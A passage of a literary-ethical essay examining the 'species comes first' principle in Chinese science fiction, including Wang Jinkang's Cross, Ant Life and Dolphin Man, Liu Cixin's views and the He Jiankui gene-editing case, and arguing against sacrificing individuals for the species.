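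The case of He Jiankui, which Deng and Xie discuss, shows that limits are useful but can fail. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. His arrest for breaking the rules presumably discouraged others, but it came after the twins were born.

### What putting the species first allows

*Cross* is the hardest test of the idea that the species comes first. Its heroine, Mei Yin, belongs to a secret group of scientists who think that viruses become milder if people leave them some room to live. She steals smallpox from a Russian institute, weakens it, and puts it in the birthday cake of Xiaoxue, an orphan she loves as a daughter. The infection scars Xiaoxue's face. Mei Yin goes to prison, but the public gradually comes to accept the group's ideas, and techniques from her family later help Japan survive a smallpox terrorist attack.

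Zhao objects that this puts the species' "great right to survival" above the individual's small one, against the mainstream values of civilised society. Another problem is that although the plot proves Mei Yin right, she could not have known this when she infected the children. Anyone confident enough in a theory about what benefits the species could reason as she did. She also made the decision in secret, so nobody could correct her if she was wrong.

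The novel *逃出母宇宙* takes the principle further by letting survival override everything. Liu Cixin points out that even polygamy and extreme dictatorship become reasonable in its world. He treats this as a morality for the end of the world and says he would welcome more optimistic stories in which humanity's core values survive. That would limit the principle to emergencies, but leaders can declare an emergency whenever it suits them.

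There is no record of Wang publicly answering these objections. His novel *Ant Life* (蚁生) may come closest to an answer. Its hero extracts a substance from ants that makes people selfless and uses it to turn a farm into a paradise. The effect wears off, people come to depend on the substance, and groups treated with different batches fight each other. In Liu Weiping's account, the hero ends up suppressing dissenters to protect his paradise. Song (2015), in *After 1989*, counts the novel among works that rework utopian ideas instead of simply rejecting them. The plot is at least a warning against forcing individuals to serve the group.

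Wang's remarks to Locus also fit badly with *Cross*. His example of human goodness was a small child's pity for one cow, whose death made no difference to the survival of cattle. In the story he was discussing, Mr. Hong gives up his life among humans to watch over the new creatures, freezing himself in Mercury's polar ice. He chooses this sacrifice, whereas Xiaoxue in *Cross* had no say in what was in her cake.

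The principle is hard to apply to replacement, even for someone who accepts it, because it doesn't specify what counts as the species. If the human genome is what matters, Yadang's implant is harmless and the webbed feet in *Dolphin Man* are a loss. But the intelligent dolphins may carry on human civilisation perfectly well, so if civilisation is what matters, the good of the species may be no reason to prefer humans to them.
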